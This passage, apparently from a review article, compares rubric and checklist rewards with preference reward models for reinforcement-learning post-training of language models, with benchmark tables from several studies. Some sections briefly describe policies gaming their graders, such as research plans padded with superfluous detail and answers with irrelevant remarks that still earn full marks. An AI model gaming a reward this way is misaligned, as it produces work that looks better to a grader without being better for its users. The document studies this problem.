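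The RLCF results are weaker evidence that checklists beat preference reward models of equal strength. The experiments didn't include a 72B preference reward model, and RLCF uses far more computation per response than the rubric-free judge because it samples 25 grades for every checklist item. Grading all the pairs took about four days on eight H100 GPUs.

### The checklist and the starting model both matter

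To test the way they wrote checklists, Viswanathan and colleagues also had the 72B model extract items directly from each instruction, without seeing any candidate responses. Training with these direct checklists gave a different result:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Direct checklists | Candidate-based checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
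| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 |

With direct checklists, RLCF lowers IFEval scores, as ArmoRM does, and so loses its main advantage. This is possibly because direct checklists tend to repeat the instruction, which an instruction-tuned model can already follow, whereas failures in candidate responses add information about what could go wrong. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that criteria written after seeing sample responses work better for judging than criteria written from the prompt alone.

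It is less clear why the candidate-based lists are better. In a manual check of 50 instructions, they scored higher than direct lists for limiting each item to a single requirement (90 to 68) and for comprehensiveness (82 to 74). When GPT-4o evaluated lists for all 500 InFoBench instructions, the single-requirement scores were nearly equal, and the direct lists scored higher for comprehensiveness (69.2 to 64.8). The candidate-based lists were preferred overall in both evaluations.

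RLCF also worked less well on a model that had not been instruction-tuned. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it raised FollowBench hard satisfaction from 38.8 to 51.7, but supervised training on WildChat reached 55.8. The Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 19.6 to 19.4. Without the verification programs, which had helped the instruction-tuned model, RLCF reached 55.3 on FollowBench and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. RLCF therefore seems better suited to refining a model that already follows instructions than to replacing supervised training.

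### Changing only the reward in online training

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison in which the policy learned from its own new responses throughout training. They changed only the reward and kept the prompts, sampling settings, optimisation settings and training budget the same. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO.

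GPT-5 wrote a weighted rubric for each prompt before training began. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then judged each criterion separately as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The preference reward model was a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues also tested combined rewards that averaged the rubric score with the same judge's rating of the whole response, and then added programs that check requirements such as word counts.

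| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork, 8B | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The rubric beats Skywork by 3.0 points on average, but almost all of that comes from IFEval. The one-point difference on IFBench, another test of precise instruction following, is about the size of the variation between runs. Skywork is slightly ahead on WritingBench.

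When the policy was trained on only overall ratings from the same Qwen3.5 model, it scored 64.6 on IFEval, practically the same as with the rubric. The IFEval gain over Skywork may therefore come from the more capable judge rather than the rubric. On WritingBench, however, the policy scored 57.9 with the rubric and 53.2 with overall ratings.

The rubric alone did well on both IFEval and WritingBench, but it didn't clearly beat both Skywork and the rubric-free judge on either benchmark. Training with Skywork didn't improve IFEval scores, and training with the rubric-free judge improved WritingBench scores only slightly. This resembles the RLCF result, although the policy and algorithm were different and the preference reward model was newer. About 5,000 of the roughly 13,000 training prompts came from a collection built around explicit constraints, which again suits tests of instruction following.

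The design doesn't control for grader size or computation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more than four times as many parameters as Skywork, although it activates only about 3 billion of them for each token. It also judges each criterion separately, whereas Skywork gives each response one score. The rubrics add GPT-5's knowledge too. Weng and colleagues later trained three other policies with the full combined reward, and all three improved on average, but there were no matching runs with a preference model.

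Rubric rewards don't always produce consistent gains. Weng and colleagues also retested Rubicon-Preview, a released model that another team had trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B using rubrics. It scored 8.6 points higher than its starting model on a newer version of Arena-Hard and 3.3 points higher on WritingBench, but 2.7 points lower on IFEval and 2.2 lower on IFBench. Its training data and settings differed from those of Weng and colleagues' own models, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In another negative result, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' unrefined medical rubric had a lower win rate than both preference reward models.

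### A larger policy and pairwise rubrics

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger policy, an in-house Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters. They replaced the preference reward model with a judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, that had no special training. They kept the starting policy, training data and other settings the same.

Their system, OpenRS, doesn't write one rubric per prompt. It starts from a general guideline, called a meta-rubric, that governs how the judge should choose and weight criteria. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one of the policy's responses at random as a reference. The judge compares every other response $i$ with that reference, lists the main differences and writes criteria that address them. It then gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (much worse than the reference) to 2 (much better) on each criterion. The reward is

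$$R_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k} + \gamma \sum_c \phi_c(i)$$

where $\phi_c$ is 1 if a program finds that the response meets constraint $c$ and −1 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets how much such constraints count. Jia and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, which follows the same principles but scores each response on its own, as most rubric rewards do.

| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
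|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Pointwise rubrics | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Pairwise rubrics | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Without that benchmark, the averages are 74.6 for the preference reward model, 74.4 for pointwise rubrics and 75.6 for pairwise rubrics. The remaining gain of about one point for pairwise rubrics comes mainly from IFScale, a stress test of instruction following. Scores on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fall slightly with both kinds of rubric.

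This is one comparison on one policy, and Jia and colleagues list wider testing across policy sizes and languages as future work. The result shows that the pattern isn't confined to 7B policies. But no run used the 235B judge without criteria, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the judge.

Skywork, a preference reward model, produced the best AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results in the RLCF comparison and raised WritingBench scores by 8.3 points in Weng and colleagues' test. These results don't support the claim in Chen and colleagues' survey that single-score rewards are "structurally inadequate" for modern training. A rubric's verdicts are also combined into a single number before GRPO uses them, so the two kinds of reward differ in how they produce that number.

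### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks is a poor guide to training value

Researchers usually test a reward model by having it score responses to the same prompt and counting how often the best response gets the highest score. On this measure, the checklists do worse than the preference reward models that they outperformed in parts of the training experiments. The table gives Viswanathan and colleagues' results on RewardBench, a standard test of this kind.

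| RewardBench category | Checklists | Skywork-27B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 80.7 | 89.9 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 71.4 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| Reasoning | 88.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 |

Weng and colleagues found the same reversal on the newer RewardBench v2. Their Skywork model scored 84.1%, the rubric-free judge 80.0% and the rubric 77.0%, yet training with the rubric produced a better policy on average than training with Skywork.

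This is partly because the tests cover different things. The checklists do worst on safety, which none of RLCF's five training benchmarks measures. They beat ArmoRM on Chat Hard, which is closer to those benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues also wrote the RewardBench checklists without using candidate responses, so RewardBench didn't measure the version that had trained the policy best.

Benchmarks also often pair clearly different responses from different models, whereas a policy in training produces many similar responses. Jia and colleagues measured this by labelling a pair "Same" whenever the judge changed its preference after the responses swapped places. Their 235B judge changed its preference on 7.4% of RM-Bench pairs and 10.6% of RewardBench v2 pairs. During training, the rate began near 30% and rose to about 45% by step 70. High accuracy on clearly different benchmark pairs therefore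 doesn't guarantee a useful signal on the harder pairs in training.

Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences, which GRPO uses. Suppose three responses have true quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10. It orders every pair correctly, but the resulting advantages are +0.73, +0.68 and −1.41, so training reinforces the mediocre second response almost as strongly as the excellent first one. Another model scores them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. It orders one of the three pairs incorrectly, but it gives a better training signal in this example because its advantages are +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46, so training reinforces only the excellent response.

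Score differences also matter in RLCF because they determine which pairs are used for training. In one published example, two responses to a request for a sentence containing "dense" were both correct. The checklist grader gave them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. A gap that large could put the pair into the training set and teach the policy to prefer wording the user never asked for. In another example, the rubric-free judge made the opposite error and gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled one. These hand-picked cases illustrate a plausible reason for the checklists' consistency, but no experiment isolates its effect.

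A reward model can also score the same response differently each time, which a benchmark score may not show. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with checkable constraints and rescored the same 16 responses to each prompt ten times. Without verification programs, the advantage of a response changed sign in 18.6% of cases, so training would sometimes have made the same text more likely and sometimes less likely. Adding the programs reduced this to 11.8%. It raised RewardBench v2 accuracy by only 0.4 points, but raised the trained policy's average by 2.1 points.

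### Better rubric judges are not yet better policies

The mismatch also means that high accuracy is only limited evidence in favour of rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a large rubric dataset by showing a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asking for criteria that explain the preference. They kept only rubrics that led the same model to pick the preferred response. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and the other to compare responses using them.

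This system averaged 70.1% across ten test sets, against 61.7% for the best judge of similar size. The judges it was compared with were language models that reason in text before choosing, so the comparison doesn't establish an advantage over preference reward models that output a score directly. For science and medical questions, two such reward models, one of them from Skywork, ranked the responses used as training examples. Rubrics learned from those rankings can reproduce the reward models' mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy gains carry over to policies on instruction-following and biomedical benchmarks.

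Jia and colleagues compare a rubric judge with a preference reward model of equal size, though only on accuracy. With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, OpenRS averaged 82.6% on four benchmarks, against 77.6% for a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs. OpenRS scored much higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench but lower on the other two. On precise instruction following it scored 26.9%, compared with 49.1% for Skywork and 73.5% for OpenRS with the 235B judge. The small rubric judge was weakest on the skill that rubric training improved most often, so grader size is hard to rule out as an explanation for those training gains. OpenRS also uses more computation than a Skywork model of the same size, because it writes criteria and verdicts and judges each pair in both orders.

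How a judge uses a rubric can matter more than whether it has one. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite apply them. The judge's average accuracy was 71.3% when it compared two responses using the rubric, 64.9% when it compared them without it, and 42.1% when it scored each response separately with yes/no verdicts on the criteria. The paper identifies ties as a weakness of separate scoring, since different responses often meet the same number of criteria.

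Their remedy replaces each yes/no verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", so two passing responses get different scores if the judge is more confident about one of them. RLCF's 0-to-100 grades, averaged over 25 samples, serve a similar purpose. Jiang and colleagues then trained the rubric writer and the judge in alternation on preference pairs. They used the resulting scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy from the RLCF experiments, and compared the results with baselines including Skywork, ArmoRM and RLCF. They report a consistent 3.0% advantage over strong baselines across reward-model tests and policy training.

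## Training experiments in medicine, science and professional work

Most of the experiments with preference reward models tested how well a policy follows instructions. On expert tasks, researchers have more often compared rubric rewards with simpler baselines, such as the untrained model or a judge that rates each response as a whole. They have evaluated the results with rubric benchmarks, which measure much the same qualities that rubric training rewards. They have also used tests with known answers, which are more independent, and human experts, who can notice qualities that no rubric lists.

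Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, and three later studies cover other expert tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to handle medical consultations (*InfiMed-ORBIT*, 2025). Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta trained a larger one to plan research projects (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to write search queries (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026).

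| Task | Policy | Main baseline | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Same policy trained on a judge's ratings | GPT-4o-mini applying physicians' criteria |
| Medical consultations | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Untrained policy | GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria |
| Science questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Same policy trained on a judge's ratings | Multiple-choice answer key |
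| Search queries | Qwen3-1.7B | Same policy trained on retrieval success | Known answers |
| Research plans | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Untrained policy | 25 human experts, plus three models applying rubrics |

Only the research-plan study had human experts compare a trained model's work with a baseline's, and only for machine-learning projects.

### Gains over a judge's overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues' science dataset, RaR-Science, has 20,625 questions on topics that match those in GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. As they did with RaR-Medicine, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on it with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini to produce every reward. The rewards differed in what GPT-4o-mini received besides the prompt and response, and in what it returned.

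| Reward | Extra information for the grader | Grader's output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | None | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| RaR-Predefined | Four generic criteria, the same for every prompt | A verdict on each criterion |
| RaR-Explicit | The prompt's own rubric | A verdict on each criterion |
| RaR-Implicit | The prompt's own rubric | One rating from 1 to 10 |

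When Gunjal and colleagues published the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, their headline result was a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. If the baseline had scored 35% on GPQA-Diamond, a 7% relative gain would be only about 2.5 percentage points. Both figures compare the best rubric reward, RaR-Implicit, with Direct-Likert, whose grader had the least information. The researchers describe the gains over Reference-Likert as small but consistent.

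A smaller experiment gives absolute scores. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct-Likert | 23.9% |
| Reference-Likert | 31.7% |
| RaR-Implicit, rubrics written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RaR-Implicit, rubrics written with reference answers | 35.9% |

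Showing the grader a reference answer without a rubric added about 8 points to the direct rating, and so did a rubric without a reference answer. The two together added 12, so the reference answer alone achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses Reference-Likert, but its lead is only 0.3 points.

The result without reference answers is still good evidence for rubrics. In a closely related run, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics that it later applied, again without reference answers, and the policy scored 32.7%. The rubrics therefore beat the direct rating by a wide margin without an expert answer or a stronger model to write them. The policy trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, close to the best result with model-written ones.

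GPT-4o-mini graded the policies both during training and on HealthBench, so a policy that learned wording this grader wrongly accepts could earn inflated scores on both. The Likert baselines were trained with the same grader, but only the rubric rewards trained the policy to satisfy written criteria, which is what HealthBench measures.

The advantage of rubrics over a direct rating also depended on the grader. Gunjal and colleagues trained more policies on synthetic medical rubrics with four graders. Using the rubric raised the score by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini (from 25.3% to 27.9%), 0.8 with Qwen 32B, 0.1 with Qwen 14B and 4.7 with Qwen 7B. They conclude that rubrics help small graders approximate larger ones, which fits the 7B result but not the 14B one.

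### Which parts of the rubric mattered

RaR-Predefined scores every response on whether it is correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than the rewards that used a rubric written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues argue that general criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes a model is likely to make in answering it.

The more elaborate features of the rubrics made little difference. On the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

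The 1.6-point gain from removing the labels may be noise, since two runs with apparently the same design, using o3-mini's rubrics based on reference answers, scored 35.9% in one set of experiments and 37.2% in another. It is safer to conclude that the labels didn't help and that a policy learns something from the less important criteria.

The pitfall result is better evidence about these particular pitfalls than about penalties in general. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to write useful pitfalls because it must anticipate the policy's most common or serious errors. Any mismatch between the pitfalls' negative wording and their positive training weights, as in the bicarbonate example, could also have made them less effective.

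### Medical training with HealthBench as a model

Wang and colleagues got much larger gains on HealthBench, using training rubrics modeled on the benchmark's own. Their method, ORBIT, starts from existing medical dialogues (2,082 in the main experiment). For each one, a search system finds similar conversations in HealthBench. DeepSeek-R1 then writes a new rubric based on the three closest conversations, their full rubrics, and 15 related criteria from elsewhere in the benchmark. The rubrics average 12 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct judges which criteria a response matches, and the reward is the sum of their points, not divided by the points available.

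The test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The total and four of the benchmark's five separate quality scores were:

| Model | Total | Completeness | Context awareness | Accuracy | Communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 24.1 | 57.5 |
| ORBIT, about 2,000 dialogues | 27.5 | 38.1 | 16.8 | 31.8 | 45.3 |
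| ORBIT, about 8,000 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 33.6 | 46.7 |
| ORBIT, about 28,000 | 37.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 | 30.5 | 70.6 |

After training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4.1. Most of the improvement was in completeness and context awareness, while communication quality fell by 15 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to safety constraints in the rubrics. It would also be consistent with the policy learning to cover more points less clearly, which is what we would expect from the argument about presence-based criteria.

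Another experiment suggests how much the resemblance to HealthBench matters. The untrained model scored 7.22, as graded by GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Training raised the score to 10.69 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rubrics without the retrieved examples, and to 17.89 when it wrote them with the examples. About two-thirds of the larger gain therefore depended on HealthBench material.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to specific criteria. Without retrieval, DeepSeek-R1 reused stock criteria such as asking how long the symptoms had lasted, and 1.29% of its criteria nearly duplicated one from another case, compared with 0.08% with retrieval. But DeepSeek-R1 could also learn from the retrieved examples what HealthBench's physicians tend to reward, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues excluded all HealthBench-Hard conversations from the examples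 and filtered out similar material, so the policy wasn't simply learning the test cases.

The method can work without a larger grader. When the untrained 4B model graded the version being trained, the score rose from 7.22 to 13.64. It rose to 14.56 with an 8B grader and to 17.89 with the 30B grader. All three runs used DeepSeek-R1's rubrics, so a stronger model still contributed medical knowledge.

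The choice of model to write the rubrics had a large effect. Policies trained on rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.2, compared with 12.3 for those trained on rubrics from GPT-5-Chat. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5-Chat's criteria, which were more generic and covered mistakes less well. If they are right, well-written negative criteria can be useful, even though Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls made no difference. The two sets of rubrics also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties.

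Before training, the starting policy already passed 42% of ORBIT's criteria in at least 75% of its attempts. Removing these criteria lowered the score only from 20.2 to 19.9. Removing all criteria passed in at least 50% or 25% of attempts lowered it to 17.9 and 18.7, respectively. A criterion that a policy passes half the time still separates good responses from bad ones, so removing it discards information.

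The comparison with the untrained model shows that ORBIT works on this benchmark, but not that it works better than training with a preference reward model or a rubric-free judge. No physician evaluated the trained model's advice. A physician did a blinded review of 60 cases, chosen because the graders disagreed about them, but the responses came from an untrained 30B model. The physician rated 90.7% of the criteria clinically meaningful and agreed with 79.6% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts.

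Absolute scores from different HealthBench experiments are hard to compare. Gunjal and colleagues' 35.9% and ORBIT's 37.3, for example, come from different conversations and graders. Even on the same benchmark, the medical model Baichuan-M2 scored 34.5 when graded by GPT-4.1 and 29.4 when graded by GPT-OSS-120B.

### Tests with known answers

GPQA-Diamond avoids most of these problems because it scores responses against an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues ran each model ten times and shuffled the answer options. The 7% relative gain is smaller than the HealthBench gain, but it is stronger evidence that rubric training improved something other than the ability to satisfy a rubric. It is weaker evidence of transfer to other fields, because the training questions covered the same subjects as the test.

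Bansal and colleagues also used known answers. They trained a model to turn a question into a search query. A fixed search system then retrieves passages, and a fixed model answers from them. They trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions, and their published rubric isn't specific to finance. The study is therefore about search queries rather than financial judgement, although they present the work as a method for financial services, where experts must judge whether a query is good.

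The rubric is the same for every question. Its four criteria cover preserving the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping key names and terms (0.25), adding terms that narrow the search (0.25) and writing one clean query (0.15). Experts graded 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into the rubric. A language model then gives each criterion a score $s_c$ of 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is

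$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

where $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ depends mainly on how many of the top passages contain the known answer and how high they rank. The share $a$ was 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55, so the rubric always counted for less than half.

The argument for a graded reward starts from a weakness of GRPO with yes/no rewards. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all of them get the same reward, and so teach the policy nothing, is

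$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time, and a yes/no reward gives them all the same score. A graded reward can still rank them by how close each came to succeeding. In a check before training, the yes/no reward gave different scores within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 41.4% for the graded retrieval reward and about 44% when the rubric was added to it.

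| Query or training reward | Answer in top 3 passages | Answer in top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% | 83.32% |
| Yes/no retrieval reward | 67.96% | 80.82% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 71.94% | 81.96% |
| Graded retrieval and rubric, $a=0.85$ | 74.00% | 83.94% |

Bansal and colleagues' headline gain of "up to 6%" is the 6-percentage-point difference between the last row and the yes/no reward. But training with the yes/no reward produced worse queries than using the original question unchanged. Compared with the original question, the full method gained 2.1 points in the top three passages and 0.6 in the top ten. The comparison with the yes/no reward also wasn't quite equal, because the training procedure replaced groups whose rewards were all identical in the graded runs but not in the yes/no run.

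We learn more about the rubric by comparing the last two rows. Adding the rubric improved both measures by about 2 points but barely changed the share of groups that provided a learning signal, so the benefit seems to come from what the criteria reward rather than from having more distinct scores. All three values of $a$ gave similar results.

The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact retrieval target. A policy trained with the graded retrieval reward for the top ten passages scored 68.98% when the test counted only the top three, nearly 3 points less than when training and test matched. With the rubric, the drop was at most 0.42 points. Two rubric-free judges that were not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher, with an average of 0.755 instead of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1.

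The largest part of this reward checks for a known answer, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "non-verifiable domains". The experiment supports adding expert criteria to a verifiable reward. Because no run used the rubric alone, it can't show how well those criteria would work on tasks with no known answer.

Evidence from actual financial prompts is more limited. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' finance win rates are based on judgments by GPT-4.1 rather than finance professionals. Chen and colleagues list legal statutes and financial guidelines as possible sources of criteria, but none of the four studies compared here used rubrics based on either for training.

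### Research plans judged by experts

Goel and colleagues built their rubrics from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, extracted up to three research goals from each paper, each with 15 criteria and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then reduced each list to ten criteria and picked the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning training set has 6,872 goals.

One goal is to find an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others describe features that are not in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The policy receives only the goal.

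A frozen copy of the starting policy graded the plans, with access to the rubric and the reference solution. For each criterion, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated. The guidelines cover problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. A criterion counted as met only if the grader listed no violations. The reward was the fraction of criteria met, minus a penalty if the final plan exceeded 750 words or broke the required format. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments.

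Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts reviewed each pair and had 45 minutes for each review.

| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to produce better outcomes | 73.4% |
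| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Goel and colleagues' abstract describes the 70% preference for the trained model's plans as a share of research goals, but their results give it as a share of individual judgements. Among the goals where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 and lost 2. This adds little to the 70% figure, because about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses would be expected if each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, whatever the goal.

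This is the most direct evidence that rubric training can produce work that experts prefer. The length limit makes it less likely that the experts simply favored longer plans. However, Goel and colleagues don't say in their main text whether the experts knew which model wrote each plan, so the study may not have been blind. Nobody carried out the plans to check the experts' predictions about which would lead to better research.

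The comparison was again with an untrained model, so it can't show that rubrics work better than another reward. Experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, help identify what mattered in training, though Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated the results instead of human experts. The model met 12.0% of criteria before training, 3.4% after supervised training on the reference solutions, and 29.7% after training with the full rubric reward.

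Grading only on the general guidelines gave 20.9%, and grading only on the goal-specific criteria gave 19.8%, so each achieved roughly half of the full gain. As in RaR, generic criteria did worse than the full combination, but they were still quite useful when a grader had to look for specific faults.

The improvements also carried over between fields. A model trained on medical research goals improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in other quantitative subjects. On the preprint goals, it outperformed the model trained on preprint goals.

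The experts' complaint about complexity matches a weakness in the grader, a frozen copy of the policy. During training, its scores for the plans' cost and effort improved, while those from Claude Sonnet 4 worsened. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps, as the plans filled up with superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100 for the expert study.

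A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rather than human experts, scored the plans for medicine and the other sciences against the rubrics and found relative improvements of 12% to 22%. On the machine-learning plans, which experts also judged, the panel's agreement with the experts was only 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues consider the panel noisy on individual plans but useful in aggregate. Its scores are a reasonable basis for detecting an average improvement, but they can't establish that medical researchers would prefer the new plans as often as the machine-learning experts did.

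## Experiments that change the criteria or their weights during training

Most of the experiments described so far kept each prompt's rubric fixed while the policy changed. GRPO learns only from differences between responses' scores, so a criterion that was useful early in training can later have no effect on the policy, even though it still counts toward the total.

### How a fixed rubric loses its signal

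Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question four more times after some training. Responses E to H all apply the formula, recommend about 150 mEq, use the patient's data accurately and mention the risk of overcorrection. None interprets the base deficit. The table shows the points each response earns.

| Criterion | Weight | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria that every response meets | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
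| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GRPO advantage | | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The saturated and unreachable criteria hold 74% of the weight but have no effect on the update. Doubling the weight of the saturated criteria would raise every reward but leave every advantage unchanged. Once all the responses also explain the partial correction and show the calculation, every advantage will be zero, even if some explanations are much clearer than others.

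*RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, measures how often criteria provide no training signal. The team trained Qwen3-4B on RaR-Medicine with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt, and collected 122,768 observations, each of one criterion on one prompt. The criterion was saturated in 35.69% of them and unreachable in 25.19%, so 60.88% provided no signal. This combined share stayed between about 59% and 61% at every checkpoint shown. Many criteria were therefore uninformative even early in training, so the policy's progress can't be the only cause.

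These labels depend partly on which responses are sampled. A criterion that the policy meets 90% of the time will look saturated in 43% of groups of eight. However, most criteria labeled unreachable were rarely met. When the team sampled 64 new responses per prompt from the untrained model, at least one response met the criterion in only 21% of the initially unreachable cases.

The model could usually meet these criteria when told about them. In a separate test of 100 unreachable cases, stating the criterion in the prompt raised the untrained model's success rate from 1.13% to 91.25%, while generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. However, some of the successful responses may have added a sentence just to satisfy the stated criterion. For saturated criteria, an independent judge found quality differences between the responses in 71% of cases.

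RuACT shows unreachable criteria to a frozen copy of the policy and trains the policy to match that copy's word predictions, but only when the copy's response scores higher than every ordinary response. It splits saturated criteria into narrower ones that share the original weight. RuACT averaged 59.1 on four medical and science benchmarks, compared with 56.5 for ordinary GRPO. A simpler change achieved most of the gain on the two medical benchmarks. Discarding groups in which every response received the same reward raised the average on those two from 45.6 to 47.8, compared with 48.2 for RuACT.

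### Adding criteria by comparing responses

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria to a human-written rubric throughout training. For each prompt, the current policy and a control model write responses. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini compares one response from each, lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to look for reward hacking and to base every criterion on one of the two responses rather than on its own knowledge.

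After eight comparisons, OnlineRubrics uses another request to merge overlapping criteria, which usually leaves about eight criteria. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy. The method can therefore penalise padding that the rubric's original author didn't foresee. In one example, the only criterion for a question about detecting carbon dioxide is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets full marks until a comparison reveals the difference.

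Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The first five rows of the table come from general training and the last four from expert training. The rubric scores are based on held-out human-written rubrics that contain none of the new criteria.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Human rubric only | OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control |
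|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| General win rate | 39.0 | 62.2 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 28.2 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Expert rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
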